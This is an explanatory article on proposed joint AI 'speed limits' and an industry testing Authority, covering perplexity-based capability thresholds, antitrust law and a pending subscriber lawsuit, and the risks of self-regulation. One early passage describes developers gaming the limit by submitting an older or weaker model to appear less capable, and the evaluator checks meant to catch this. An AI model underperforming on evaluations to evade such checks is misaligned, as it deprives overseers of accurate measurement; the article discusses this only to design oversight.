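A limit of 0.75, which a model would cross by scoring 0.74, may be hard to enforce because two companies' scores may not be comparable. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* points out that developers train on different data and divide text into tokens differently.

Two models can predict the same file equally well but get different scores because they divide it into different numbers of tokens. If the negative logarithms add up to 300 for each model, one that divides the file into 300 tokens scores 300 / 300 = 1.00, while one that divides it into 400 scores 300 / 400 = 0.75. The second model would be at the limit and the first far from it. Evaluators could solve this by dividing instead by the number of characters in the file, which is the same for both models.

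They would also need a shared test text that no developer had trained on. A company could lower its score by training on the text, but under a limit it would want a higher score, so that it seemed less capable than it was, and might submit an older or weaker model. The evaluators would therefore have to inspect training records and computing clusters to make sure they were testing the company's best model, and return during training in case the score crossed the limit between visits. Embedded evaluators would be well suited to this work. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) also predicts that rivals would need some form of outside audit before they trusted each other's figures.

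The measure would still miss some dangers. A developer can make a model better at hacking by letting it reason for longer, which doesn't lower its perplexity. Pachocki admits this, which is presumably one reason he wants the limits to be based on other measurements too. Somebody would also have to decide when the monitoring milestone had been reached. If each company decided for itself, the firm limit would become discretionary again.

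Altman called Pachocki's post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. Pachocki named no first limit or starting date, however, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. Developers can agree that there is a danger much more easily than they can agree on the limit at which to stop. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that keeps improving itself without limits, Asianet Newsable reported. But The Vanguard USA found no sign that another developer had agreed to Pachocki's idea.

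### Would the companies break antitrust law?

A joint slowdown could break American antitrust law if a court found that it unreasonably restricted competition. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (xAI's current name) and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent subscribers nationwide, and claim that on 12 September, when Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's essay, the companies agreed to slow down. They also claim that slower progress makes a subscription less valuable.

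The plaintiffs object to competitors agreeing to slow down for safety, but not to a company deciding to do so on its own (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). That distinction favours the evaluator pledges, which each company made separately, although a court might ask whether two matching promises concealed an agreement.

The pending case looks difficult to win, because the plaintiffs have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Several executives praised an essay on the same day, but that may show only that they liked it. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that plaintiffs need more than parallel behaviour to get such a case past its first stage. A rulebook signed by the Authority's members would put an agreement in writing, which would make a later lawsuit easier to bring.

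Good intentions might not protect the Authority from antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 and said the society should make it to Congress instead. Courts could respond the same way to a developer that argued competition made AI too dangerous.

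Most of the Authority's reported work carries less antitrust risk than a slowdown would. Competitors often write technical standards together, and courts usually weigh a standard's benefits against any harm to competition. A common form for reporting incidents would probably survive a legal challenge. Pachocki's limit is much riskier because competitors would be promising not to improve their main products beyond a certain point.

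Amodei wanted the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to start work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Both positions are reasonable if they apply to different kinds of agreement. The companies can probably agree on how to report incidents without a waiver, but they would be unwise to agree on a capability limit without one.

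Even a waiver might not fully protect the three AI companies. If the Justice Department promised not to sue, customers still could, and successful antitrust plaintiffs can collect three times their losses. Reliable protection would probably take an act of Congress. FINRA has some protection because courts have held that the SEC's close supervision of the industry's rules can exempt them from antitrust law. The AI companies gave up a chance at similar treatment by going ahead without federal oversight.

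### Would the Authority shut out smaller rivals?

Cohere's Aidan Gomez objected to Silicon Valley setting standards for everyone else and accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The newspaper China Daily made a similar complaint about Amodei's call for coordination, comparing it to a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

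Hassabis's proposal partly addresses the objection by exempting models below the frontier, such as those from most start-ups and universities, and by putting open-source representatives on the board. But the exemption wouldn't help a smaller company that reached the frontier. If a full set of tests cost $10 million, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it on testing one model, while one with $200 million would spend 5 percent. The Authority could reduce this problem by charging developers according to revenue.

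Control over the rules may matter more than cost. In 1980, American makers of steel electrical conduit, the tubing that protects wires, recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote an influential safety code and vote at its annual meeting to keep plastic conduit out of the code. The proposal to allow plastic conduit failed by 394 votes to 390. A maker of plastic conduit sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the steel companies were not immune from antitrust liability.

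If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic held most of the votes, they could pass a testing rule without anyone else's support. The rule could suit models that run on their own servers but be impossible for downloadable models to meet. A board with an independent majority, which TechCentral says was part of Hassabis's plan, would make that much harder. The companies haven't announced whether they kept the independent majority.

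Hassabis wanted to test frontier models from every country, but an American body can't make Chinese developers such as DeepSeek submit theirs. Federal law could at least keep an untested model off the American market, which a private body couldn't do.

### Can the companies police themselves?

Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation wasn't enough for AI, and the former Meta executive Nick Clegg also criticised the idea, Stan reported. The worry is that the Authority's founders would pay for it, help write its rules and be the first companies it judged. The nuclear industry's institute had the same conflict of interest, but the industry also had a regulator that could shut down a plant.

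One reply is that a government agency could be worse. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) argues for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator that the White House controls. Politics could distort an agency's decisions, and the president has called the danger of AI destroying humanity a hoax. A private body could also pay technical staff more than the government does and update its tests every few months. But these arguments support a body that is independent of both politicians and the companies it judges. The Authority would be independent only of politicians unless its founders gave up control of the board.

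Another reply is that a private body could be a first step. Hassabis expected voluntary testing to become compulsory once the tests had been shown to work, and the body's work would be useful to any government that later wanted to require testing. Membership in US brokers' associations also went from voluntary to compulsory, though slowly. A 1938 law let the associations register with the SEC, and the one that later became part of FINRA opened the next year. Brokers didn't have to join, but members could refuse outsiders the discounts they gave each other, so staying out was expensive. Congress didn't require nearly all brokers to join until 1983.
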